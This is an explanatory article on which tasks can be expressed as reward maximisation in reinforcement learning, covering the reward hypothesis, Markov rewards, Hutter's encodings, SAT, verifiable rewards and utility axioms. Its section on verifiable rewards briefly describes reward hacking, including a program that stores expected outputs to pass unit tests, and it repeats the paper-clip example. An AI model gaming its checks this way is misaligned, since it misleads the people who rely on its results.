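# Which Tasks Can Be Cast as Reward Maximisation: The Expressive Power of Reinforcement Learning

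## What reward is and what it means to express a task

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to maximise the total of a numerical signal, called the reward. Engineers use it to train programs that play games, steer robots, choose which advertisements to show and, more recently, to improve language models. In every application, someone has to express what they want as numbers. This is easy for chess, where the reward can be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every move before the end. For a task like "keep the workshop running well", it is not obvious what the numbers should be, or whether any numbers would work. Whether every task can be expressed as a reward depends a good deal on what we mean by "task" and "express".

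### The agent, the environment and the return

At each step, the agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment responds with a new observation and a reward. The *history* is the full sequence of observations and actions so far. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) define it broadly, as a function that takes the history and the latest observation and gives a probability for each action. They define the environment as a function from histories to probabilities for the next observation, so the next observation can depend on something the agent did a million steps ago.

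Most of the theory assumes more structure than that. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the usual simplifications. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the world has a state, the next state depends only on the current state and the latest action (possibly with some randomness), and the agent receives a noisy or incomplete signal of the state. For example, if a maze has many identical doors that each require a different action, a robot can't tell from its camera image alone which door it is facing, so a good policy has to use the history. If the observation reveals the state completely, the POMDP becomes a Markov decision process (MDP), and the agent can ignore the past because the current state contains everything that matters for the future.

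The agent's aim is a total over time. If the rewards are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the *return* is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, as Murphy calculates, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86, and after 17 steps for 0.84, so the agent does slightly better by hurrying. With γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. A factor below 1 also keeps the total finite when the interaction never ends, provided the rewards are bounded. Because both the environment and the policy may involve chance, the agent maximises the *expected* return, the average over everything that might happen.

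Take a robot in a building with two rooms. It starts in the hallway, where it can sweep (reward 1, and it stays there) or walk to the workshop (reward 0). In the workshop it can assemble parts carefully (reward 2 per step) or hastily (reward 1.5 per step), and it never leaves. With γ = 0.9, two of its policies have these returns:

- Sweep forever: 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.
- Walk to the workshop, then assemble carefully: 0 + 0.9 × (2 + 0.9 × 2 + …) = 0.9 × 20 = 18.

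The workshop policy has the higher return. With γ = 0.2, sweeping has a return of 1.25 and the workshop policy 0.5. The two policies tie at γ = 0.5. The building and the rewards are the same in every case, so the discount factor is part of the statement of the task.

### The reward hypothesis

The claim that this scheme covers all goals is called the reward hypothesis. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought ...". This signal is the reward, and "scalar" means that it is a single number. Taha, in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, dates the hypothesis to 2004 and credits it to Sutton. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, a summary for the AI company DeepMind, credit it jointly to Sutton and Michael Littman, who lectured on it in 2017.

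Bowling and colleagues explain why the reward hypothesis matters by combining it with John McCarthy's definition of intelligence. McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, defined it as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". If both statements are right, solving reinforcement learning is enough to build AI, since an agent that can maximise any reward can pursue any goal. (The later "reward is enough" hypothesis is a different claim, about where the abilities that make up intelligence come from.) *Why Reinforcement Learning is Important*, a short essay on a machine-learning blog, presents the general RL problem, in which rewards and observations may depend on the whole history, as a language for almost any problem in AI, but notes that nobody can solve it in that generality. So even if the reward hypothesis is true, nearly all the work of building AI could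 remain.

The reward hypothesis is also vague, because "well thought of" could mean many things. Bowling and colleagues take it to mean that for any preference over outcomes, there is a reward and a discount under which expected return orders policies exactly as the preference does. They show that this holds for exactly those preferences that satisfy a set of axioms. People still disagree about which real goals satisfy them. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) locates the difficulty in biological drives that work as minimum requirements. A fixed formula can combine several drives, such as hunger and thirst, into one number. But if an animal must keep some quantity above a floor on average before anything else counts, no single reward maximised in expectation can represent the goal.

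What does a reward of 7 mean, anyway? Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, answer that on its own it means nothing. They treat reward as a notation, and its meaning as the preference over behaviour that it stands for. Two different sets of numbers can then mean the same thing. Add 5 to every reward in the robot's building and, at γ = 0.9, every policy's return rises by 50, and their order stays as it was. (This works because the robot never stops. If some policies ended the episode early, a flat bonus per step would favour the ones that dragged it out.)

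### Three senses of "express"

If the meaning of a reward is a preference over behaviour, then a reward expresses a task when its preference agrees with the task's. Different authors require different degrees of agreement. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), the research paper behind the DeepMind summary of the same title, starts from a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and an agent, Bob, who learns only from the reward Alice sends. It separates what Alice's task is from how she conveys it.

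The least Alice can ask is that the policy she wants has the highest expected return. Call this the optimal-policy sense.

Often she would accept any of several policies. She then marks those as acceptable and the rest as unacceptable, and the reward has to separate the two groups. Abel and colleagues distinguish a strict version, in which all the acceptable policies tie for the highest return, from a looser one, in which each acceptable policy only needs a higher return than every unacceptable one. They give an environment and a set of policies for which a reward can meet the looser condition but not the strict one.

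In the ranking sense, expected return must rank all the policies as Alice would. Abel and colleagues apply this to deterministic policies and let Alice leave some pairs uncompared. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, require a complete ranking that includes policies that choose at random, which is much harder to satisfy. One can also rank individual sequences of events instead of policies, as in "reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or failing that the halfway point within twenty".

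A reward that ranks every policy correctly also makes the right policy optimal, but a reward can make the right policy optimal and still rank the others incorrectly. This can happen in the two-room building. Suppose hasty assembly damages the machines, so Alice prefers careful assembly to sweeping, and sweeping to hasty assembly. At γ = 0.9, the returns are 18 for careful assembly, 13.5 for hasty assembly and 10 for sweeping. Careful assembly is optimal, as it should be, but hasty assembly ranks above sweeping. The reward therefore also fails to separate the policies Alice finds acceptable (careful assembly and sweeping) from the one she doesn't. In this case, reducing the reward for hasty assembly to 0.5 per step corrects the order, because its return drops to 4.5, below that of sweeping.

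Subramani and colleagues prefer the ranking sense because training often fails to find the optimal policy, and an objective that orders the imperfect policies correctly is then more likely to be a useful training signal. Under the original rewards, a half-trained robot that switches from sweeping to hasty assembly raises its return from 10 to 13.5, even though hasty assembly is the worst option available to it. Abel and colleagues make a similar point with a small grid containing a goal square and a fire. "Reach the goal as fast as possible" identifies the best behaviour, but it does not distinguish an agent that idles at the start from one that walks into the fire.

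### What the reward may depend on

In the workshop, the problem was one particular reward. Other tasks cannot be expressed by any reward of a certain form. The most important form is the Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

In an example from the DeepMind summary, a robot on a grid should go all the way round a central obstacle. Either direction is acceptable, but no other behaviour is. On any given square, a clockwise move is right if the robot has been going clockwise and wrong otherwise. A Markov reward has to be the same number in both cases, so no such reward places the two circuits strictly above all other policies.

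Once the reward may depend on the history, the difficulty goes away. Suppose Alice can give every history h a score u(h). Bowling and colleagues point out that she can then pay, for each new step t,

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h),

which is the change in score that the step brings about. When these rewards add up, the intermediate scores cancel, and the total is the score of the whole history minus the score of the empty one. Any goal that comes down to maximising an expected score over histories therefore has a history-based reward, almost by definition.

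A reward that depends on the whole history can require far more memory than a Markov reward. With 10 possible observations and 4 actions, a Markov reward on observation–action pairs is a table of 40 numbers, while there are 40¹⁰, or about 10¹⁶, different histories of ten steps. Bowling and colleagues note that an agent or observer with limited resources may be unable to compute a history-dependent reward, and Abel and colleagues give the growth in the number of histories as one of their reasons for studying Markov rewards. In practice, rewards tend to depend on some of the history but not all of it. Murphy cites work on the video game Minecraft, where it is hard to tell from a single moment whether an agent has completed the task "shear the sheep to obtain wool". The researchers trained a reward model that takes the last several frames of video and the text of the goal as input.

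Whether a reward counts as Markov also depends on what the state includes. Murphy observes that one can always enlarge the state to include whatever part of the past matters. If the circling robot's state includes the direction of its last move as well as its square, a reward of 1 for continuing in the same direction is Markov and expresses the task. A claim that no Markov reward can express some task is therefore always relative to a choice of state.

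### When the environment is not known in advance

A reward that expresses a task in one building can also fail to express it in another. With the original rewards, if the workshop door sticks and opens on only one attempt in ten, the return from heading for the workshop and assembling carefully falls from 18 to about 9.5. Sweeping still returns 10, so it is now the best policy, although Alice's wishes haven't changed. She could fix this by giving a reward of 0.5 for both sweeping and hasty assembly, which ranks the policies in her preferred order whether or not the door sticks. However, Abel and colleagues prove that for some tasks, a suitable reward exists in each of several environments, but no single reward works in all of them.

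So a claim about what reward can express has to specify whether the environment or the reward comes first. Abel and colleagues mostly fix the environment and then look for a reward. Subramani and colleagues compare ways of stating objectives across every finite environment, but allow a new reward in each. Bowling and colleagues begin with the goal, which they define as preferences over histories, without mentioning an environment. The environment only limits which histories can occur. They use this order because an intelligent agent has little left to work out if the goal already lists which policies are good in a known environment.

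### Stating a task, learning it and getting what was meant

Everything so far concerns whether a suitable reward exists. Whether an agent can learn to maximise that reward with a feasible amount of experience is a separate question, and so is whether the trained agent does what its designer intended.

In chess, the reward takes one line to state but is hard to learn from. A program that starts with random moves receives only one informative number, at the end of a long game, with no indication of which moves mattered. Abel and colleagues note that reward defines the task and can also provide "bread crumbs" that make it easier to learn. These two roles can conflict. Adding a reward for capturing pieces may speed up learning but produce a program that captures pieces even when doing so loses the game.

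An agent can also learn to maximise its reward without behaving as its designer intended. Murphy repeats the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an agent that is rewarded for making paper clips and turns the world into a paper-clip factory, because its designer forgot to rule that out. A better reward may well have existed, but proving that one exists does not help a designer who wrote down a different one.

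Different kinds of evidence can settle different parts of these matters. An explicit encoding, which turns some other problem into an environment with a reward, shows that the problem can be stated this way, but not whether any agent could solve it in a reasonable time. Axioms cover a whole class of goals at once, but only for someone who accepts them as a description of goals. A single counterexample can refute a claim about all tasks without showing how common such tasks are. Proofs about learnability and computational complexity usually concern the worst case in a class of environments, and a practitioner's own environment may be much easier. A controlled experiment can measure how much one change, such as a longer delay before a reward, hurts performance, though only for the algorithms tested. A trained system shows that one task, one reward and one learning method can work together,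 but it is often hard to tell which of its many ingredients made it succeed.

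## Turning prediction, games, optimisation and other computable problems into reward

In *On Learning to Think* (2015), Jürgen Schmidhuber writes that "any task with a computable description can be formulated in the RL framework", and that the RL problem is therefore as hard as any problem in computer science. He cites a 2005 book by Marcus Hutter rather than arguing for this himself. Hutter had already published the constructions behind the claim in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) and *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003). Hutter instead writes that all tasks that require intelligence can naturally be framed as maximising an expected utility. He supports this with worked examples, not a theorem about all tasks, but the examples suggest a method that covers far more problems than he discusses.

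### Four encodings

For each class of problem, Hutter describes the problem in its usual form and the best possible way to solve it. He then chooses actions, observations and rewards so that an agent maximising expected total reward behaves exactly like the best solver.

| Problem | Action | Observation | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sequence prediction | A guess at the next bit | None needed | 1 if the guess is correct, 0 if not |
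| Two-player game | A move | The opponent's reply | 0 until the end, then 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw |
| Function minimisation | An input y to try | The value f(y) | −f(y) |
| Supervised learning | An answer to the latest question | A question, with or without its answer | 1 if the answer is correct, 0 if not |

Prediction is the simplest of these problems to turn into reward. The environment holds a sequence of zeros and ones, and the agent guesses one bit at a time, receiving a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The agent needs no observation because it can work out each bit from its guess and the reward. Over m guesses, the return is m minus the number of errors, so a predictor with fewer expected errors has a higher expected return. The best policy is to guess whichever bit is more probable given the earlier ones.

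In the game encoding, the environment is the agent's opponent and plays minimax. On each turn, it picks the move that leads to the worst final result for the agent, assuming that both sides play as well as possible from then on. Hutter shows that the reward-maximising agent also plays minimax against this opponent. If the opponent makes mistakes, minimax is no longer the best policy, because an agent that can spot the mistakes can exploit them. The task of playing chess well therefore depends on the opponent.

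Games vary in length, so Hutter pads the short ones with dummy moves, and he treats an illegal move as a loss. The padding affects how the agent plays, even though the rewards for each game stay the same. Hutter's 2000 report considers an agent that plays game after game, without padding, until it has used up a fixed number of moves. A strong player then does well to keep its games short, and may prefer a quick draw to a slow win. Suppose it can either win the current game in 80 more moves, or draw in 2 and then win two new games in 40 moves each. After about 80 moves, the slow win has earned 1, while the draw has led to 2.

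In supervised learning, a program learns from examples that come with the right answers. Hutter describes a set of 18 objects that differ in size, colour and shape. Some observations are complete examples, such as "small red circle: red". Others are questions, such as "big green square: ?", and the agent earns a reward of 1 for naming a property that the object has. The examples carry nearly all the information, so the agent only has to learn from the rewards that its job is to fill in the question mark.

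Without the examples, the program can learn only from the reward, which carries very little information. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) mentions a simpler encoding of classification, with one action for each class. If a program has to choose among 1,000 labels and is told only whether its choice was right, a wrong answer rules out one label and leaves 999. In supervised learning, it would have seen the correct label. Both versions have the same optimal policy, but the encoding without examples discards most of the information that makes the original problem easy to learn.

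### Why minimisation needs exploration and prediction doesn't

Hutter's examples of function minimisation include finding the shortest round trip through a set of towns (the travelling salesman problem), cutting the cost of making a car, and choosing paintings that a particular person will like. In each case, the designer may want to minimise the sum of all the values tried or only the last one. The reward is −f(y) after every trial if the sum matters, but 0 until the final trial if only the last value does. Hutter points out that an agent that doesn't know the rules can't learn them from those zeros, so the second version works only if the agent minimises many functions in a row.

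He uses a small example to show what minimisation requires of an agent. The function f takes the input 0 or 1 and returns 1, 2, 3 or 4. There are 4 × 4 = 16 such functions, all equally likely. At the start, both inputs have an expected value of (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/4 = 2.5, so a greedy agent, which considers only the next reward, has no reason to prefer either. Suppose it tries 0 and finds that f(0) = 2. Input 0 now gives 2 for certain, while input 1 still gives 2.5 on average, so the agent tries 0 again. It learns nothing new and repeats 0 for ever, even though f(1) has a one in four chance of being 1.

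An agent that minimises the expected total compares two plans for the n trials left. Staying with 0 gives a total of 2n. Trying 1 gives 2.5 on average the first time, but afterwards the agent knows both values and can keep to the smaller. The smaller value is 1 with probability 1/4 and 2 otherwise, or 1.75 on average, so the expected total for this plan is 2.5 + 1.75(n − 1). The plans tie at three trials, with a total of 6 each. With four trials left, exploring gives 7.75 against 8, and with a hundred it gives about 176 against 200. If the trials never end and the agent discounts future values by a factor γ, exploring is better whenever γ is above 2/3. The greedy agent, which has γ = 0, gets stuck because it doesn't maximise the long-run return, not because the encoding is wrong.

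Acting greedily does no harm in bit prediction, because the agent sees the bit whatever it guesses, and its guess doesn't affect later bits. In minimisation, however, the agent learns f(1) only by trying 1. *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (2024) formalises a similar contrast by proving, under cryptographic assumptions, a separation between reinforcement learning and supervised learning.

The argument about prediction depends on there being only two possible symbols. If the symbols are the letters a to z and the agent is told only "right" or "wrong", a wrong guess rules out only one of the 26 letters, and what the agent learns depends on what it guessed. The agent may then benefit from guessing a less likely letter to gain information. The designer can avoid this by including the true letter in the next observation.

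### Pose, check, pay

The same pattern works for any problem whose answers a program can mark. The environment is a program that does the following:

1. It picks an instance of the problem and presents it as an observation.
2. It reads the agent's action, or a series of actions, as an answer.
3. It runs a checker on the answer.
4. It pays 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails, then stops or poses another instance.

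When the environment poses a single instance, the expected return is the probability that the agent's answer passes, averaged over the instances it might pose. The reward therefore ranks policies by average accuracy. A policy that solves the easy 99% of instances and fails on the hard 1% has an expected return of 0.99. A designer who mainly cares about the hard instances has to pose them more often or give a larger reward for solving them.

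Developers of language models now call this recipe "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) sets the reward to 1 if the verifier returns "true" and 0 otherwise, and *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) gives symbolic verifiers and unit test suites as typical checkers. Such a reward effectively eliminates reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what its designer wanted, according to the survey, but this holds only if the checker accepts exactly the right answers. Unit tests run a program on a limited number of inputs, so a program that stores the expected outputs for those inputs will pass.

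### Satisfiability, encoded twice

Boolean satisfiability (SAT) is a good test of the recipe. The problem is to find true-or-false values for some variables that make a formula true. Take

(x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃) and (not x₂ or not x₃).

The parts in brackets are called clauses, and every clause has to be true. Two of the eight possible assignments work. One makes x₁ and x₃ true and x₂ false, and the other makes only x₂ true. SAT is important because it is NP-complete, which roughly means that a fast method for SAT would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

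In the simplest encoding, the agent sees the formula, chooses the whole assignment as a single action, and receives a reward of 1 or 0. The reward comes immediately, so there is nothing to plan, but the agent has to choose among 2ⁿ actions for n variables, which is 8 in the example and about 10³⁰ for a hundred variables.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SATURN*, trained language models on SAT with almost this reward. Each answer receives a single score: 1 for a complete satisfying assignment, 0 for a wrong answer and −1 for an answer in the wrong format. On formulas with five variables and five clauses of three variables each, training raised the smaller model's success rate on a single attempt from 36.7% to 70.3%. Five variables have only 32 possible assignments, and a random one satisfies five such clauses about half the time, which is better than the model did before training. On a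 harder set of formulas, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds rose from 10.1% to 24.2% for the smaller model and from 36.1% to 64.2% for the larger one. So a pass-or-fail reward can train a model to solve small instances, but these results don't show whether it would work on formulas with hundreds of variables, where an untrained model might never earn a reward.

In the other encoding, the agent sets one variable per step. The observation is the formula plus the values chosen so far, and the only two actions are "true" and "false". The reward is 0 until the agent has set the last variable, then 1 if the formula is true. This reward is Markov, since the observation contains everything the reward depends on. Each step has only two options, but there are still 2ⁿ possible assignments, and a bad choice doesn't affect the reward until the last step. In the example, an agent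 that sets both x₁ and x₂ to true has already failed, because one clause now requires x₃ to be true and another requires it to be false. It receives 0 for the second step, as it would have for a good choice, and misses the reward of 1 only at the third.

Without discounting, the best expected return from any partial assignment is 1 if some completion satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. An agent that could always compute these values would have solved SAT, so splitting the answer into steps doesn't make the problem any easier. Discounting shrinks every policy's return on a given formula by the same factor, but it gives less weight to formulas with more variables. At γ = 0.99, the reward is multiplied by 0.37 for a formula with a hundred variables and by 0.91 for one with ten.

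Rewarding each clause that the assignment satisfies gives more feedback than a pass-or-fail reward. On satisfiable formulas, this keeps the same optimal policies but can change the ranking of the others. Take a formula with ten clauses, a cautious policy that always satisfies nine, and a bold one that satisfies all ten half the time and six the other half. With the pass-or-fail reward, the bold policy has a return of 0.5 and the cautious one has 0. With a reward per clause, the cautious policy has a return of 9 and the bold one has 8. The designer has to decide whether satisfying nine clauses out of ten has any value. The *Technical Survey* describes partial credit that remains verifiable as the main open gap for practitioners.

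### What the checker has to compute

The recipe needs a checker, and some checkers are much harder to run than others.

Liu and colleagues note that checking an assignment for SAT takes time proportional to the length of the formula. Solutions are also easy to check in the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks for a closed route that visits every point of a network exactly once, because a program only has to follow the route. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) reports an experiment in which small language models learned to tell correct cycles from incorrect ones without learning to produce correct ones.

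A small change to the question can make the answer much harder to check. Suppose the agent has to say whether a formula is satisfiable. For "yes" it could supply a satisfying assignment as evidence, but for "no", no known kind of evidence is always short. To mark a bare "yes" or "no", the environment has to solve the problem itself, unless it uses formulas whose status its author already knows. Liu and colleagues avoid this difficulty by generating only satisfiable formulas and asking for the assignment. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes the usual solution for mathematics questions, which is to store a reference answer in advance so that the checker only has to compare the agent's answer with it.

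The choice of reward can also affect how easy a problem is to encode. For the travelling salesman problem, a designer might give a reward of 1 for the shortest route and 0 for any other, but computing that reward requires knowing the shortest route. Hutter's reward, minus the length of the route, requires only addition and has the same optimal policies. His game encoding is harder to implement because the environment is a perfect opponent. To run it for chess, someone would first have to build a perfect chess player. Hutter acknowledges that the behaviour of such an opponent is usually hard to calculate.

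For some tasks, nobody can write an exact checker. *Soft-SVeRL* observes that a response may meet some of a user's requirements and not others, so no single test of correctness fits. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* treats long proofs in ordinary prose as less verifiable, because comparing a proof with a reference doesn't establish whether the proof is correct. In Hutter's painting example, the function to minimise is in someone's head, and that person judges each painting. The agent still gets a reward, but the environment now includes a human, and it is no longer clear that the task has a "computable description".

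Some problems cannot be solved by any program. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it eventually halts or runs for ever. Suppose an agent is shown a program and must answer which it will do. If the agent answers "halts", the environment can run the program and give a reward of 1 when it stops. If the agent answers "runs for ever", no finite run can confirm this, so an environment that gives rewards only after checking will never reward that answer.

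A computable reward can express the halting task if later rewards count in full (γ = 1). The environment gives the answer "runs for ever" a reward of 1 immediately, then −1 if the program ever halts. It gives the answer "halts" a reward of 1 when the program halts. A correct answer therefore has a total of 1 and an incorrect one a total of 0. No program can follow the optimal policy on every instance, even though a program can compute each reward. With discounting, the wrong answer can have the higher return. At γ = 0.99, if the program halts after 100 steps, "halts" has a return of 0.37 and "runs for ever" has a return of 0.63.

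Even the undiscounted scheme cannot handle some questions, such as whether a program halts on every possible input. If a computable environment always gave the correct answer a higher total than the incorrect one, a second program could track both running totals and guess whichever answer was ahead. It would change its guess only finitely many times before settling on the correct answer, and logicians have proved that no program can do this for this question.

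Whether Schmidhuber's claim is true therefore depends on what "computable description" means. If it means that a program can pose each instance and score each answer in finite time, the claim is true almost by definition, because that program is the environment. If it means only that someone can state the task exactly, the claim is false when the environment must be computable.

### What an encoding proves

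Hutter acknowledges that encoding a problem as reward maximisation achieves little by itself. In the travelling salesman problem (TSP), an agent that knows the map and maximises reward will name the shortest route on its first attempt, but only because it is defined to search every possible route. With 20 towns there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ round trips. Without an efficient approximation, he writes, "we have not contributed anything to a solution of the TSP". He thinks the approach has more to offer when nobody can write down the function to be optimised, as with the paintings, because the agent needs only the value of each thing it tries.

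Because SAT can be encoded as a reinforcement learning (RL) problem, a method that quickly solved every RL problem would also quickly solve SAT. *Why Reinforcement Learning is Important* similarly argues that nobody can solve RL in full generality, because RL can encode classification. This supports Schmidhuber's claim that RL is as hard as anything in computer science. Encoding SAT as RL shows that RL is at least as hard as SAT, but it doesn't help solve SAT.

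The usual definition of the RL problem also ignores computation time, so a policy that takes a century to compute counts the same as one that takes a millisecond. Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, objects to this and wants the difficulty of a task to reflect the number of computational steps needed to find an acceptable policy, including the steps spent trying out and verifying candidates. He also argues that strict turn-taking between agent and environment fits some tasks badly, especially those psychologists use to test people and animals.

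Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for a given limit on computing time, they can construct an MDP in which the best policy needs somewhat more time and every policy within the limit earns an arbitrarily lower return. They build on a classical theorem that programs can decide more questions when they have more time. The environment must also decide such a question to judge the agent's actions, so this is another case in which checking takes a lot of computation.

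Recasting a prediction problem as reward maximisation can also weaken the guarantees we can prove. Suppose the agent no longer knows the probabilities that govern its environment and has to learn a sequence from scratch, and the shortest program that generates the sequence is K bits long. A theoretical predictor designed for this task makes a number of errors at most roughly proportional to K. For a general reward-maximising agent on the same sequence, Hutter could prove only a limit of the order of 2ᴷ. For K = 20, the limits are a few dozen errors for the predictor and about a million for the agent. Hutter suspects that the agent's true limit is lower, because he couldn't find a sequence on which it does that badly.

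These encodings all take a problem that already has a score, such as errors, wins, route lengths or passes, and turn that score into reward. They can't show that a goal like "keep the workshop running well" has a score, so they support the reward hypothesis less strongly than the word "any" in Schmidhuber's sentence suggests.

### Which version of reinforcement learning?

Authors define what Schmidhuber calls "the RL framework" differently. They disagree about whether the agent or the environment moves first, which numbers can be rewards, and whether agents and environments may act at random. In *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander and Pedersen (2021) ask whether such differences matter. Some obviously do, since reward can't express any preference if the only permitted reward is 0. It is less obvious whether a framework that allows only 0 and 1 is weaker than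 one that allows every whole number.

Alexander and Pedersen study four versions of reinforcement learning, one for each combination of deterministic or random agents with deterministic or random environments. To compare two versions, they look for a translation that turns each agent of version A into an agent of version B, and each environment of version B into an environment of version A. The translation must preserve the order of performance, so that one agent of version A does worse than another in a translated environment exactly when its translation does worse than the other's in the original environment. They prove that translations exist for five of the twelve possible pairings of a source and a target, and not for the other seven. No two versions can be translated in both directions, so by this standard no two are equivalent.

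The proof relies on whole-number rewards. If nothing is random, an agent's total reward is then a whole number, but with randomness its expected return can be a fraction. For example, an agent that first tosses a weighted coin to choose between a policy that earns 0 and one that earns 1 can have any fraction in between as its expected return, depending on the weighting. A single environment can therefore have infinitely many agents with returns of 1/3, 2/5, 3/7 and so on, always rising but never reaching 1/2, and another agent with a return of 3/4. No set of whole numbers has this order, because only finitely many whole numbers fit between any two. Translating a version with random agents into the fully deterministic version would give every agent a whole-number return, so no such translation can preserve the order. Alexander and Pedersen don't know whether the result still holds if rewards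 can be fractions, as they often are in practice.

For a single encoded problem, a designer can usually work around such restrictions. The 16-function example has rewards from −1 to −4. If only 0 and 1 are allowed, the environment can give a reward of 1 with probability (4 − f(y))/3 and 0 otherwise, and expected return will rank the policies as before. If randomness isn't allowed either, the environment can give a reward of 1 on 4 − f(y) of the next three steps. The choice of allowed rewards matters more for claims about all agents or all environments. Alexander and Pedersen give the example of the "reward is enough" hypothesis, and complain that its proponents never make clear which numbers can be rewards.

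## The axioms under which a preference can be written as a reward

Alice starts with no score for a goal like "keep the workshop running well", only opinions about which ways of running the workshop are better than others. The axiomatic approach is to start from these opinions and work out what conditions they must meet for numbers to represent them. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed it in the 1940s for their theory of games, and since 2019 several researchers have extended it to reinforcement learning.

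### Four axioms and a number for every history

Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a preference over histories. Because chance affects which history occurs, the preference must also cover lotteries, which are gambles such as a 70% chance of one history and a 30% chance of another. A ranking of the histories alone doesn't determine how to rank the lotteries. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that if someone prefers x to y and y to z, we still can't tell whether they would rather have y or a coin toss between x and z.

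Suppose the robot can spend a day assembling parts carefully, sweeping, or assembling parts hastily and damaging the machines. Alice prefers the three days in that order. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms are:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, Alice prefers one of them or is indifferent. She may like sweeping and mopping equally, but she can't have no view.
- Transitivity: if she prefers careful assembly to sweeping, and sweeping to hasty assembly, she prefers careful assembly to hasty assembly.
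- Independence: mixing the same thing into both options doesn't change her preference. If a power cut will stop all work with probability 1/2, she still prefers "careful assembly unless the power fails" to "sweeping unless the power fails".
- Continuity: some gamble between the best day and the worst is exactly as good as the one in the middle. She might be indifferent between sweeping and a gamble with a 40% chance of careful assembly and a 60% chance of hasty assembly.

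These break-even odds determine the scores. If careful assembly scores 1 and hasty assembly scores 0, sweeping must score 0.4. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a preference satisfies the four axioms if and only if there is a score u such that Alice always prefers the lottery with the higher expected score. The score is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, as with temperature scales.

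### Two rewards that come too easily

Once every history has a score, Alice can use the history-based reward described earlier, which equals the change in score at each step. The reward hypothesis therefore holds for every preference that satisfies the four axioms, provided the reward may depend on the entire past.

This result is nearly empty, because the axioms don't relate the score of one history to the score of any other. Even if the robot knows Alice's opinion of a thousand histories, it can't infer her opinion of the next one. Computing the reward may also take unlimited memory. If Alice wants every borrowed tool returned, and the robot can borrow any number of tools, computing the reward requires keeping a count that can grow without limit. Most ways of scoring histories can't be computed by any program, because there are more of them than there are programs.

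Another easy construction starts from the behaviour the designer wants. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh take any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state and give a reward of +1 whenever the agent does what the policy would do and −1 otherwise, which makes that policy optimal. If expressing a goal means only this, the reward hypothesis is true, but the designer has to know the right action in every state before writing the reward.

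This reward also ranks the other policies by how often they agree with the chosen one, which may not be how Alice ranks them. In the two-room building, suppose the chosen policy is to walk to the workshop and assemble carefully, which has a return of 10 at γ = 0.9. Sweeping forever has a return of −10. Walking to the workshop and assembling hastily has a return of −8, because its first step agrees with the chosen policy. Hasty assembly again ranks above sweeping, although Alice likes hasty assembly least.

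### How a step changes the value of what follows

A Markov reward needs a fifth axiom that connects the scores of different histories. Bowling and colleagues build one from the fact that preferences can express amounts. Suppose Alice wants to convey that A beats B by as much as C beats D. She can do this by being indifferent between a coin toss for A or D and a coin toss for B or C, because

½u(A) + ½u(D) = ½u(B) + ½u(C)

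rearranges to u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D). With a weighted coin, she can convey that one difference is some multiple of another.

Write t·A for the lottery in which step t happens first and A follows. (In the history-based reward, the new step came at the end. Here it comes at the beginning.) The new axiom, temporal γ-indifference, requires each step t to have a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all lotteries A and B,

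u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)(u(A) − u(B)).

So putting t in front scales the difference between any two futures by the same factor. The axiom itself uses only preferences. Alice must be indifferent between these two gambles:

- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B;
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A.

If γ(t) = 1, the two futures are equally likely, and Alice doesn't mind which of them has t in front of it, even if one is far better than the other. Someone who wants pasta for dinner unless they had it for lunch violates the axiom, because eating pasta for lunch reverses their ranking of dinners.

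The reward now takes two lines to derive. Alice's score has no natural zero, so let the empty history, in which nothing has happened yet, score 0. Take B to be the empty history. Then t·B is just the step t, and the equation becomes

u(t·A) − u(t) = γ(t)u(A).

Call u(t) the reward r(t), and let A be a single history h. Then

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

Applying this repeatedly to a history of three steps gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃). This is the usual return, except that the discount can vary from step to step.

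Bowling and colleagues call the full result the Markov Reward Theorem. A preference satisfies all five axioms if and only if some reward and discount, each depending only on the latest step, give scores that obey this equation and whose expected values order lotteries as the preference does. Conversely, if the equation holds, then u(t·A) − γ(t)u(A) equals r(t) for every A, so it is the same for B, and rearranging gives the axiom.

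The reward is unique up to multiplication by a positive number. Adding a constant to every reward could change the preference, because it would favour longer histories.

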